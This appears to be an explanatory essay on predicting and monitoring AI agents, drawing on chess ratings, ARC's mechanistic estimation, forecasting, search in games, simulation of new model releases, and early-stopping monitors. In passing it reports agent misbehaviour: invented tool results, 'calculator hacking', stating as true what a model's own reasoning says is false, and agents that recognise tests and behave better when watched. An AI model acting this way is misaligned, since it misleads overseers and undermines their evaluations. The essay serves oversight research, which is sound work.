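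Suppose a spectator has a 40% chance of naming each of the stronger player's moves, independently of the others. The chance of naming 40 in a row is about 10⁻¹⁶. Under the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, someone rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a draw counts as half a win. With a lead of 800 points, this is 0.99. The spectator needs only the two ratings to forecast the result.

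You can't always predict the outcome of a game when you can't predict your opponent's moves. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* describes an opponent who picks at random among moves that look reasonable to you. You would be as unsure of each move as against a grandmaster, but you'd have no reason to expect to lose.

By the same reasoning, simulating a strong agent with a weaker model gives biased results. The weaker model tends to replace good moves with worse ones, so the agent will lose too many of the simulated games, and running more games will not correct this.

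The argument fails if the overseer has the goal wrong. A chess engine programmed to lose as quickly as possible could be just as hard to follow move by move, but a forecast that it will win would be exactly wrong. Competence alone doesn't reveal the goal. In an example from Arbital, people find a giant alien machine that is plainly well designed. They might infer that its makers were more intelligent than humans without knowing what it was for. Similarly, a refund agent might have learned to seek good customer ratings, which sometimes conflicts with following the shop's refund rules.

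A known goal may also allow several outcomes. A capable agent that has to settle a customer's complaint might pay a refund, send a replacement or offer credit. The overseer can be confident that the agent will settle the complaint without knowing how much the settlement will cost the shop.

Evenly matched opponents cause a different problem, because their efforts to steer the result offset each other. In the Elo formula, a player's expected score falls from 0.99 with an 800-point lead to 0.64 with a 100-point lead and 0.5 with none. When the ratings are equal, knowing that both players want to win doesn't help predict the winner.

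### Estimating behaviour from a network's structure

An overseer that has an agent's code or weights could look for a shortcut in them instead of relying on the agent's goal. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, is trying to estimate a neural network's average behaviour by analysing its structure, using no more compute than running it on random inputs. It wants to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour too rare to turn up in a sample.

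ARC's *Competing with sampling*, from November 2025, gives a simple case. Suppose an alarm goes off only if three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. Someone who understands the network well enough to know that the conditions are independent can multiply their probabilities to get the alarm's probability, 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities takes about three million samples, while estimating the alarm's probability by sampling it directly would take about 10¹⁸.

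ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it never assumes that unseen cases resemble the ones already seen. The term has no formal definition, but an ARC researcher gave an example from number theory in June 2026. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. Scoring a thousand random numbers would give an estimate of the average score with a typical error of about 0.03. A mechanistic estimate can start by treating the scores as independent tosses of a fair coin, in which case the average should be within roughly 1/33,000 of zero.

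Mathematicians have proved that the two scores are about equally common, but independence is only an assumption. The researcher argues that if the assumption is false, there must be an explanation that someone could give the estimator to correct its estimate.

An overseer can estimate the average output of a network M by running it on 1/ε² random inputs and averaging the results. The expected squared error is then ε² times the variance of M's output. ARC's general conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a mechanistic estimator can do as well on average in about the same time if it receives an explanation of M's structure that is not much longer than M's list of parameters. Since the explanation could simply contain the answer, ARC requires the estimator to answer a question chosen at random from a large family of questions about M.

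ARC applies the principle even to arbitrary programs, as long as they must stop after a million steps. This doesn't contradict the limits on prediction, because the estimator gets enough time to run the program many times, doesn't have to find the explanation itself, and may make errors.

#### Random networks

The main result so far is for multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer multiplies a list of *n* numbers by a table of weights and then applies a fixed function to each result. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study networks with random weights. Their method describes all possible inputs at once using summary statistics called cumulants. The simplest are the averages and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the numbers depart from a bell curve. The method goes through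 the layers in order, calculating how each one changes these statistics, and gets the average output without running the network on any individual input.

With a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes time proportional to *n*/ε². The proof assumes that the fixed functions are polynomials and that ε² is no larger than about 1/*n*².

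In experiments on networks 256 numbers wide, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations. In clock time the method was often slower, because ARC had not optimised the code.

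The structural method's advantage over sampling was greatest for rare events. With a budget equal to 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about 1 in 5,700. The structural method kept its relative error below 30% for events a hundred times rarer.

Depth remains the main difficulty even with random weights. ARC acknowledged that its methods break down as networks get deeper, and it set up a contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve them. The first phase used networks 256 wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. In *predicting a network without running*, a contestant compared sampling with methods that don't run the network, and found them almost equal at the first-phase size. The depth at which sampling became the better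 method rose from about 24 layers at width 64 to more than 48 at width 1,024.

The organisers made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep for the second phase, which closed in October 2026. The structural approach did far better on these networks. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo, a contestant ranked around tenth, measured a roughly 200-fold advantage over sampling on a score that combines error and the amount of computation used.

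ARC has also tried the approach outside neural networks. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports that the approach roughly matches sampling at counting the solutions to random logic formulas, but is further behind on the permanent, a quantity computed from a table of numbers much as a determinant is.

#### Trained networks

The overseer is mainly interested in trained networks, where ARC has made much less progress. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method keeps the statistics that matter most in a random network, but training can make others important. In 2025 ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with two layers of weights, of which only the second is trained. The ARC researcher wrote in June 2026 that the organisation did not fully understand any non-trivial example of learned structure.

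Some networks may be impossible to analyse from their weights alone. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. A structural estimator given only the finished weights would fail on a network scrambled in this way. ARC therefore plans to follow the training process and record structure as it forms, and hopes that this takes no more computation than the training itself.

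An agent that acts over many turns adds a further difficulty because it applies the same policy repeatedly to a growing history. The closest case ARC discusses is the recurrent network, which reuses the same weights at every step. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than the networks it has handled, because reusing weights allows more complicated structure to arise by chance.

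Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, writes that he can find out how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain type of maths problem only by running it. He thinks it very likely that all computational behaviour has a good explanation. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives a less than 50% chance that finding such explanations is not much harder than training the networks, and about a 10% chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

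## Where simulation and direct prediction have been compared, which did better?

Overseers can seldom tell from theory whether they need to fully simulate a given agent, so they have to look at how well simulation and direct prediction work in practice. Economists, game programmers and AI developers have all tried both on the same problems. The economists' comparison is the best controlled, because both methods used the same data and the same kind of model.

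### Economic forecasts

To forecast unemployment six months from now, an economist can fit a model that predicts the next month from recent ones, then feed each prediction back in until the forecast reaches month six. Economists call this an iterated forecast, and it corresponds to turn-by-turn simulation. A direct forecast, which corresponds to outcome prediction, uses a model fitted to predict six months ahead in one step.

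The choice between simulation and direct prediction involves a trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is error that remains however much data the forecaster has. Variance is error from estimating the model on limited data.

Iterated forecasts are prone to bias. Suppose a series, measured as its distance from its average, follows

*y*ₜ₊₂ = 0.8 *y*ₜ + noise

Each month has a correlation of 0.8 with the month two before it and no correlation with the month in between. A one-month model that uses only the latest month therefore predicts the average for next month and, when iterated, the average again for the month after. A direct two-month model captures the 0.8 correlation and accounts for 64% of the variance. More data won't improve the iterated forecast, but giving the one-month model the last two months as inputs will, and the two forecasts then agree.

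Direct forecasts tend to have more variance than iterated ones. Suppose a monthly series keeps 80% of its distance from the average each month, plus noise. After six months, 0.8⁶, or about 26%, of the original distance remains. Both methods can estimate that 26%, but in large samples the direct estimate has about two and a half times the variance of the iterated one. This is because the direct model compares values separated by six months of noise, while the one-month model compares values from neighbouring months.

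Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, tested both methods on 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002, covering output, employment, construction, interest rates and prices. For most series the forecasts began in 1979, and they refitted the models every month using only the data up to that date. Each model predicted a series from its own past values, using the last four months, the last twelve, or a number of months chosen by one of two statistical criteria, BIC (which tends to choose fewer months) and AIC (which tends to choose more). The table gives the direct forecast's mean squared error divided by the iterated forecast's, averaged over all the series. A figure above 1 means the iterated forecast was more accurate.

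| Memory of the model | 3 months ahead | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Twelve months | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Chosen by BIC | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| Chosen by AIC | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.09 |

Direct forecasts were slightly better at short range when the models had short memories. At two years, iterated forecasts were better with every kind of model. Among all eight versions, an iterated one was the most accurate for about 70% of series at three months and 81% at two years. Much of the theory had favoured direct forecasts, on the grounds that a simple one-month model is unlikely to have the right form. The results suggest that the one-month models had little enough bias that their lower variance more than made up for it.

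The exceptions were the 35 series for prices, wages and money. When both methods used the previous four months of data, direct forecasts of these series one year ahead had 13% less squared error than simulated ones. The advantage disappeared when both used twelve months, as it does in the example with the two-month pattern.

*Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems* (Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann) reaches a similar conclusion from theory and simulated data. Iterated forecasts do better when estimation error is the main problem, which is typical of small samples and long horizons. Direct forecasts may do better when the one-step model is wrong about how the series changes over time.

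With nonlinear models, the usual account of bias can reverse. *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Green, Day and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a one-step model with three terms: the latest value, the value before it, and the product of the two. Applying the model twice produces a formula with five kinds of term, including the square of the latest value. A direct two-step model of the original form has only three, so the iterated model can sometimes represent a relationship that the direct one can't. However, one-step fitting may not find that relationship. In the two-month example, applying a coefficient of about 0.89 twice would give the correct 0.8, but fitting the model to one-month changes gives a coefficient of zero.

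Green and colleagues also show that iteration multiplies the variance of the one-step model by a factor that depends on how sensitive the repeated model is to its coefficients. They then trained deliberately tiny neural networks to predict two steps ahead on ETTm1, a standard forecasting data set. The iterated networks had lower average error, but their results varied more between training runs. The experiment used only one data set, a very short horizon and very small networks, so it shows only that the reversal can happen.

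The economists' results might encourage an overseer with few records of an agent to simulate it turn by turn. A thousand recorded refunds of ten turns each contain 10,000 examples of what the agent does next, but only 1,000 outcomes. However, simulating an agent differs from economic forecasting in two ways. An iterated economic forecast passes a single expected value from month to month. A refund agent either asks for confirmation or doesn't, and an average of the two can't serve as the history for the next turn, so the overseer has to sample whole runs. The economists also converted each series to a form in which disturbances tend to die out, whereas an agent that opens the wrong order may never recover.

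### Rollouts and value networks in Go

A Go program has to judge who is ahead in positions that are far from finished. For years the best programs did this with rollouts, playing the game to the end many times with quick, rough moves and counting the wins. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo added a value network, a neural network trained to predict the winner from the position alone. AlphaGo scored a position as

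(1 − λ)*v* + λ*z*

where *v* is the value network's prediction, *z* is the result of a rollout, and λ sets the weight on the rollout. With λ = 0 the program relies on outcome prediction, and with λ = 1 it relies on simulation to the end.

An equal mix of value network predictions and rollout results worked best. DeepMind reported that it won at least 95% of games against versions that used only one of the two. The value network estimated roughly how a game between strong players would end, while a rollout reached a definite result using the moves of a much weaker player. A single prediction by the value network was nearly as accurate as rollouts using DeepMind's strong policy network, and took about 15,000 times less computation.

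In 2017, AlphaGo Zero dropped rollouts and used a network for every evaluation. It won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind had also changed the training and the network, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of dropping rollouts.

AlphaGo Zero still simulated moves, but its simulations stopped well before the end of the game. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes step by step. Starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest score, which is the move's average result so far plus a bonus. The bonus favors moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. When the program reaches a position it hasn't examined, the network evaluates it, and the program adds that evaluation to the record of every move on the path.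 After many repetitions, the program plays a move based on how often the search chose each one.

AlphaGo Zero combines a short simulation with a prediction of the outcome. The simulation made it a much stronger player. DeepMind gave it an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, and 3,055 when the same network chose moves without lookahead.

### Chess with and without search

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) makes a finer comparison in chess. Its tournament included AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design. Each played in three forms. The first played the move its policy network rated highest. The second looked one move ahead and chose the move leading to the position its value network rated best. The third ran 400 simulations of tree search.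 The table gives each form's Elo rating in the tournament and the share of 10,000 chess puzzles it solved.

| How the program chose its move | AlphaZero rating | AlphaZero puzzles | Leela rating | Leela puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network only | 1,777 | 56.1% | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Value network, one move ahead | 1,992 | 82.0% | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Tree search, 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% | 2,858 | 99.6% |

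Both programs improved as they looked further ahead. Search added 478 points to AlphaZero's value network and 440 to Leela's, which corresponds to an expected score of about 93% or 94% per game. Search also used much more computation. A policy network needs one evaluation per move, looking one move ahead takes around 20 to 30, and the search runs 400 simulations. The tournament therefore doesn't show which method plays best with the same amount of computation.

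Ruoss and colleagues also trained their own networks to play without search. They had the chess engine Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each of 15.3 billion moves, then trained the networks to predict those estimates. The largest network had a rating of 2,299 in the tournament, compared with 2,711 for the version of Stockfish that produced the estimates. Its predictions were quick to make, but much of the computation for search had moved from the game to the training data, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish's computing time to produce.

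Search-free play has improved since then. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network on games that Leela had played against itself with search. Playing the network's top-ranked move after a single pass gave a rating of 2,374. The 2024 network was rated 2,299 and used more than fifty times as much computation. Looking one move ahead raised the new network's rating to 2,466 but took about twenty times as much computation as the single pass.

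A better network also makes search stronger. The full Leela program gained over 100 points when Monroe and colleagues replaced an older network with theirs. Versions of Leela with such networks won several online computer tournaments in which they beat Stockfish.

It is hard to tell from published ratings how far search-free play still trails play with search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists Stockfish at 3,652 and Leela at 3,444 in April 2026, and the network that Ruoss and colleagues trained at 2,895. But the first two ratings come from games between engines, and the third comes from fast online games against people. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point out in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that the same network rated only 2,299 against other programs.

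Miłosz and colleagues show more directly that a network without search is weakest where the result depends on a long, exact sequence of moves. They gave the Chessformer network positions with a forced checkmate. It solved 99.9% of those that needed one move, 98.8% with two moves, 92.6% with three, 77.2% with four and 58.0% with five. Longer solutions offer more chances to go wrong, but this explains only part of the decline. If the network were equally reliable at every move of a solution, its accuracy per move would still have dropped from 99.4% in two-move mates to 89.7% in five-move ones.

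In 71% of the puzzles the network failed, the winning move was its second choice, so even a brief search that checked that move might have corrected many of these errors. Further training through self-play, still without search, raised accuracy on four-move mates to about 81%.

The same researchers trained another copy only on puzzles, which are difficult positions picked for having one right answer. It solved 96.8% of a large puzzle set, up from 93.9%, but its playing strength fell by about 258 points, so its puzzle score was a poor measure of how well it played whole games.

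Search can't make up for a poor evaluation. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and revise search programs, which they tested on more than 400 games. In most board games, the best programs improved on the evaluations they started from. But against the easiest settings of specialised engines, they scored at most 10% in Go on a small board and 7% in chess. In the card game Hearts, where players can't see each other's hands, search gave no consistent advantage over playing directly from the rules of thumb that guided it.

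All these results measure how well a program plays, not how well it predicts another player. A chess search looks for good moves by both sides, but an overseer needs to predict the moves a particular agent will make, including the bad ones.

### Modelling a particular opponent

A program designed to exploit or cooperate with a specific opponent faces a problem much closer to the overseer's. Stefano Albrecht and Peter Stone surveyed the methods in 2018. Some reconstruct the opponent's policy from its past actions, which lets the program simulate the opponent's next moves. Others classify the opponent or infer its goal or plan. A neural network can also compress the opponent's past actions into a short list of numbers that the program's own policy takes as input. The program then learns how to respond to each type of opponent without simulating its moves one by one.

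In model-based opponent modelling, which Xiaopeng Yu and colleagues proposed in 2022, the program simulates how its opponent might improve its policy in response to the program's own, and how it might improve again after that. The program then gives most weight to the simulated opponents that best match what the real opponent has done. Yu's team reported that this method adapted better than earlier ones to opponents with fixed policies and to opponents that were learning or reasoning about the program.

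Yuheng Jing and colleagues combined the two approaches in 2024. Their network takes a record of the opponent's recent behaviour and produces a move for the program, a prediction of the opponent's moves, and an estimate of the final result. The program can play the suggested move at once, or use the predictions to simulate a few steps before deciding. Jing's team reported that simulation made the program adapt better. As in chess, it also used more computation for each decision.

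Search has added very little to the prediction of human chess moves. Monroe and colleagues trained a model, Maia-3, to predict a person's next move from the current position, the seven before it, and both players' ratings, which serve as a very short summary of each player. On 884,049 positions from online games, it predicted the person's move correctly 57.1% of the time. Allie, an earlier and larger model, was correct 55.7% of the time without search and 55.9% with it. People often miss the best move, so finding better moves has limited value for predicting theirs. The seven earlier positions helped Maia-3, even though they have almost no bearing on which moves are good.

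At 57.1% per move, the chance of naming ten moves in a row would be only about 0.4% if the errors were independent.

Modelling an opponent can also do harm when the opponent can exploit the model. In poker, a search program has to fill in the hidden cards. Li and colleagues at DeepMind compared a standard way of doing this with a new one that made inferences from the opponent's actions. They measured exploitability, which is how much a perfect adversary could gain from knowing the program's strategy. The new method raised it from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker, a simplified form of the game, and from 0.47 to 0.57 in liar's dice.

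The paper attributes this result to deception. If the program takes a large bet as a sign of strong cards, an opponent with weak cards can bluff, and the search then plans against a hand the opponent doesn't have. Exploitability measures only the worst case, so the same model might still help against opponents who don't know about it. For an overseer, the worst case matters most when the agent can work out how the overseer interprets its behaviour.

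### Regenerating replies before a release

The closest comparison to the overseer's task comes from OpenAI's work on forecasting how a new model will behave. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. A new model wrote the next reply in each conversation, and a second model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing facts, harassment or claiming to have finished work that wasn't done. The researchers used the share of replies with a fault as their forecast. For GPT-5.4, they improved the method after the model's release but finalised their forecasts before looking at the real rates.

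They compared the simulation with two alternatives. The first was OpenAI's existing set of tests, made up of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The second was the assumption that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one.

The simulation was much better than the difficult prompts at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common, though the comparison rests on only 13 cases. These were the rates that both methods could forecast and that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 across three releases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where the tests found no violations by any model and so couldn't indicate a direction. Like the chess puzzles, the prompts were chosen to be hard, and results on them were a poor guide to ordinary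 use.

Assuming no change was a much stronger baseline. For GPT-5.4, the simulation scored better than this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Some of its errors were very large, as shown in the table, which gives rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model's rate | Simulation's forecast | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
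| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning says is false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false statements about tools would roughly triple, which could not have been predicted from the old rate. It was off by a factor of 21 on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. Using the old rate as the prediction for calculator hacking was off by a factor of only about three.

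The simulation was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. When successive models behave alike, as they often do, the previous rate, measured in real use, is hard to beat. An overseer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, so it can't use the simulation only for those. It could still start from the old rate and treat a large simulated change as a reason to investigate.

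The largest errors came from the simulated surroundings, which differed from the real ones. The researchers suspect this was mainly because the simulation generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they say they have since fixed. The use of conversations from an older model's users mattered less.

Developers can repeat this method more easily than outsiders, who have no access to private conversations. The researchers tried substituting 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection gathered in 2023 and 2024. With WildChat, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The method still correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time.

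### How many turns to simulate

In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues also continued the conversations for several turns instead of one and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. They give no further details, and the result concerns chat, where many faults are visible in a single reply, so it is weak evidence about agents whose faults develop over many actions.

The result suggests a way to study late turns with less simulation. An overseer who wants to know whether a new refund agent asks for a yes at turn eight can take real conversations that reached the end of turn seven and have the new agent continue from there. This requires one simulated turn instead of eight, and small simulation errors can't accumulate over the first seven turns because those turns are real.

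However, the method can miss some of the new agent's mistakes because an older agent wrote the first seven turns. If the new agent tends to open the wrong order at turn four and then act on it at turn eight, the recorded conversations may not include that situation. Restarting at turn four would reveal the first mistake but not what the agent does about it later. Only a simulation that continues from the new agent's own actions can show the later behavior, so longer simulations are most useful when the new agent is likely to reach situations that the old one didn't.

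Simulations also need realistic surroundings. A coding agent may make hundreds of software tool calls, and each reply affects what it does next. Williams and colleagues tested simulated tool replies using about 120,000 recorded sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used its coding agent, Codex. They had a new model continue each session while another model simulated the tools. A model acting as judge then compared the real and simulated continuations and had to identify the real one.

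At first the simulation fooled the judge only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the model playing the tools more to work with:

- the original session, so that it could repeat the real reply to an identical request;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands;
- a searchable collection of real tool replies from other sessions;
- access to network services that let it read information but not change anything.

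With all of these, the simulation fooled the judge 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean that the judge was guessing. When the researchers simulated the same model that had produced the sessions, the simulated rates of misbehaviour were also similar to the real ones. The judge's failure is weaker evidence than the similar rates, since a more capable judge might have noticed differences.

Realism also affects whether the agent treats the situation as a test. When a copy of GPT-5.2 classified records of the same model's behaviour, it labelled at least 98.9% of the standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones. An agent that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would with customers, and simulating more turns of an obvious test would not correct that.

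For an overseer with a fixed budget, these results favour prioritising accurate surroundings and many different real starting points over longer runs.

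## How early in a run can its end be predicted?

An overseer can let an agent start work instead of simulating it, read its turns as they happen, and stop the run early if it seems likely to fail. How much this helps depends on how soon the overseer can predict the outcome from those turns.

Even an overseer that spots every mistake immediately can't see mistakes the agent hasn't made yet. Suppose the refund agent has a 5% chance on each of its ten turns of making a mistake it can't recover from. It then succeeds in about 60% of runs (0.95¹⁰). By the end of turn four, it has made such a mistake in 18.5% of runs, which is 46% of the runs that will fail. The overseer ranks those runs as more likely to fail than every successful run, but it can't tell the other 54% from successful runs, so its AUROC is 0.46 + 0.54/2 = 0.73. The AUROC rises to 0.88 after turn seven and 1 after turn ten. If the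 agent can sometimes recover, an early mistake is weaker evidence that the run will fail.

### Research agents that change direction

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's own uncertainty predicts failure. Five open-weight models answered difficult questions from three benchmarks by searching the web and reading pages. With every tool call, each model stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also computed four measures of uncertainty from the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote. They took runs of at least 11 steps, cut them at each tenth of their length, and checked how well each signal separated runs that would fail from runs that would succeed.

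Halfway through a run, none of the signals had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and at 90% of the run all were still below 0.70. At the last step, the AUROC for stated confidence rose to 0.85. Using the lowest confidence so far, instead of the latest, raised the halfway AUROC only to 0.62. Classifiers that combined five signals did no better than confidence alone.

Li and colleagues attribute the delay to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search and starts another. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster of the 1940s to 1960s who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with 70% and then 65% confidence. It then switched to headmasters whose pupils won a Nobel Prize, and finally combined the two clues. Its confidence was lowest, at 55%, on the search that led it to the right man.

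The researchers detected switches by looking for phrases such as "try a different approach". On BrowseComp, the benchmark that includes this question, 87% of runs contained at least one switch, and the average was 8.5 per run. Both figures are probably underestimates, because the method missed about a quarter of the switches in a hand-labelled sample.

In the five steps before the last switch, confidence barely correlated with correctness (below 0.15). Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. Harder questions lead to more switching, so difficulty could have produced this pattern. To check, the researchers divided one model's runs into easy, medium and hard questions. In each group, the AUROC was close to chance just before the last switch (0.49 to 0.57) and much higher five steps later (0.74 to 0.82). This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, since steps after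 the last switch are also closer to the end of the run.

The wording of the request for confidence may also be a problem. In the main experiments, the request was for the likelihood that the next step would find useful information, rather than the likelihood that the run would succeed. However, two other versions about the final answer gave the same pattern for one model on two of the benchmarks.

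If switching is the cause, confidence should be informative earlier in tasks where an agent can't easily start afresh. Coding is one example, because the agent has to work with files it has already changed, whereas a web search leaves nothing behind. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, three models' confidence halfway through a run had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78. Only half of the Terminal-Bench runs examined contained a switch.

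An outside monitor may also detect trouble before the agent reports it. In one illustrative test, a second model read GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs, looking for signs such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the runs, the monitor's AUROC was 0.680, compared with 0.560 for the agent's own confidence. At completion, the agent's confidence did better, at 0.933 compared with 0.806 for the monitor. A monitor can see repeated failures well before the agent has an answer to be confident about. But repeated failures may also indicate a hard question, and these scores compare runs on different questions.

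### Hard tasks and bad runs

Pooled AUROC compares every failed run with every successful one, whatever task each was attempting. Within-task AUROC compares only runs of the same task by the same agent. In the example of two programming tasks, a predictor that never looked at a run scored 0.90 pooled and 0.50 within each task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues explain such gaps by splitting the pooled score into two parts. If *w* is the share of pairs that come from the same task and agent, then

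pooled AUROC = *w* × (within-task AUROC) + (1 − *w*) × (AUROC for all other pairs)

In the example, 18 of the 100 pairs come from the same task, so *w* is 0.18 and the pooled score is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

The more tasks there are, the smaller *w* becomes. In the main collections studied, it was at most 0.00068. If a monitor there went from guessing to perfection on runs of the same task, and nothing else changed, its pooled AUROC would rise by at most 0.00034. Pooled AUROC therefore barely measures whether a monitor can tell a bad attempt from a good attempt of the same task.

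The table shows both scores for about 80,000 attempts at programming tasks by three Llama 3 models. The predictor used the opening turns, and the researchers compared it with an "oracle" that used only each model's failure rate on each task.

| What the predictor used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
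| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Failure rate only | 0.945 | 0.500 |

Short runs drop out of the later rows, which could distort the trend. But among runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task score still rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

The Llama models are weak by current standards, and failures of stronger agents were harder to predict. In 67,074 attempts by Qwen3-Coder, the within-task score stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 up to turn twenty. Among 17 models doing everyday assistant tasks, the score was 0.832 for the weakest and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. A likely reason is that weak agents fail visibly, by repeating errors or getting stuck, while a strong agent's failed attempt may look sound until the final tests.

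Access to the agent's internals didn't help much. Classifiers trained on the internal activations of two open models during their first ten turns had average within-task scores of 0.509 and 0.513. For one of the models, the data ruled out a score above about 0.55. The same activations could be used to identify almost perfectly which code repository the agent was working on, so a classifier could easily use them to recognise the task.

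Cutting runs at a fraction of their length is also a problem because an overseer watching a live run doesn't know when it is halfway through. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published monitor and tested it a quarter of the way through each run, where it scored 0.630. It scored 0.566 when they instead stopped it after a fixed number of turns, which gave it about as much to read. The run's final length alone was enough to score 0.614. Li and colleagues also cut runs by fraction, so their halfway results, though weak, may still be slightly too high.

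### What stopping early has to pay for

Stopping a run saves the rest of its cost, but the overseer loses a success if the agent was going to succeed. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, express this trade-off as a rule. Let *g* be the share of total running costs that stopping avoids, *m* the cost of monitoring as a share of the same total, and *r* the share of successful runs that the monitor stops by mistake. Stopping multiplies the cost per solved task by

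(1 − *g* + *m*) / (1 − *r*)

so it pays only if *g* > *m* + *r*.

A monitor that predicts failure well can still raise the cost per solved task. When Claude Opus 5 monitored coding runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, it ranked failures better than any other monitor in the study. Stopping runs early avoided 16.0% of the running costs, but the monitor's own fees equaled 44.9% of those costs, and it stopped 4.3% of the successful runs. The cost per solved task rose by 34.7%.

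An overseer with a fixed budget can also save money by choosing its tasks well. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs of 500 programming tasks to compare ways of spending a limited number of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. One policy prioritised tasks that another model had often solved and that took few tokens to attempt. With two million tokens it solved 162 tasks, compared with 53 for a policy that took the tasks in turn. The comparison somewhat favours the first policy because it was given each task's average token use in advance.

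On a second model's runs, the researchers added a monitor that could stop an attempt after five turns. At every budget, the average number of solved tasks fell by 0.6 to 4.2 out of 250, though these differences could be due to chance.

They then simulated monitors of different accuracies to find out how accurate one must be to help. A monitor needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens and 0.93 with five million. The real early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55. On the Qwen3-Coder runs, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens. These thresholds apply to particular benchmarks and budgets. They are probably so high because a policy that already avoids hard tasks leaves few failing runs for a monitor to stop.

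### Monitors that report savings

Several monitors do save computation, but most have been shown only to tell runs apart across different tasks, so their savings don't necessarily contradict these results.

StopLoss monitors an agent with small language models that read its last three actions and the replies to them, starting at step five. Liang and colleagues trained the models on finished runs of other tasks. On runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, the monitor's AUROC at step five was about 0.64. Each agent ran each task only once, so the experiment can't show whether the monitor distinguishes between attempts at the same task.

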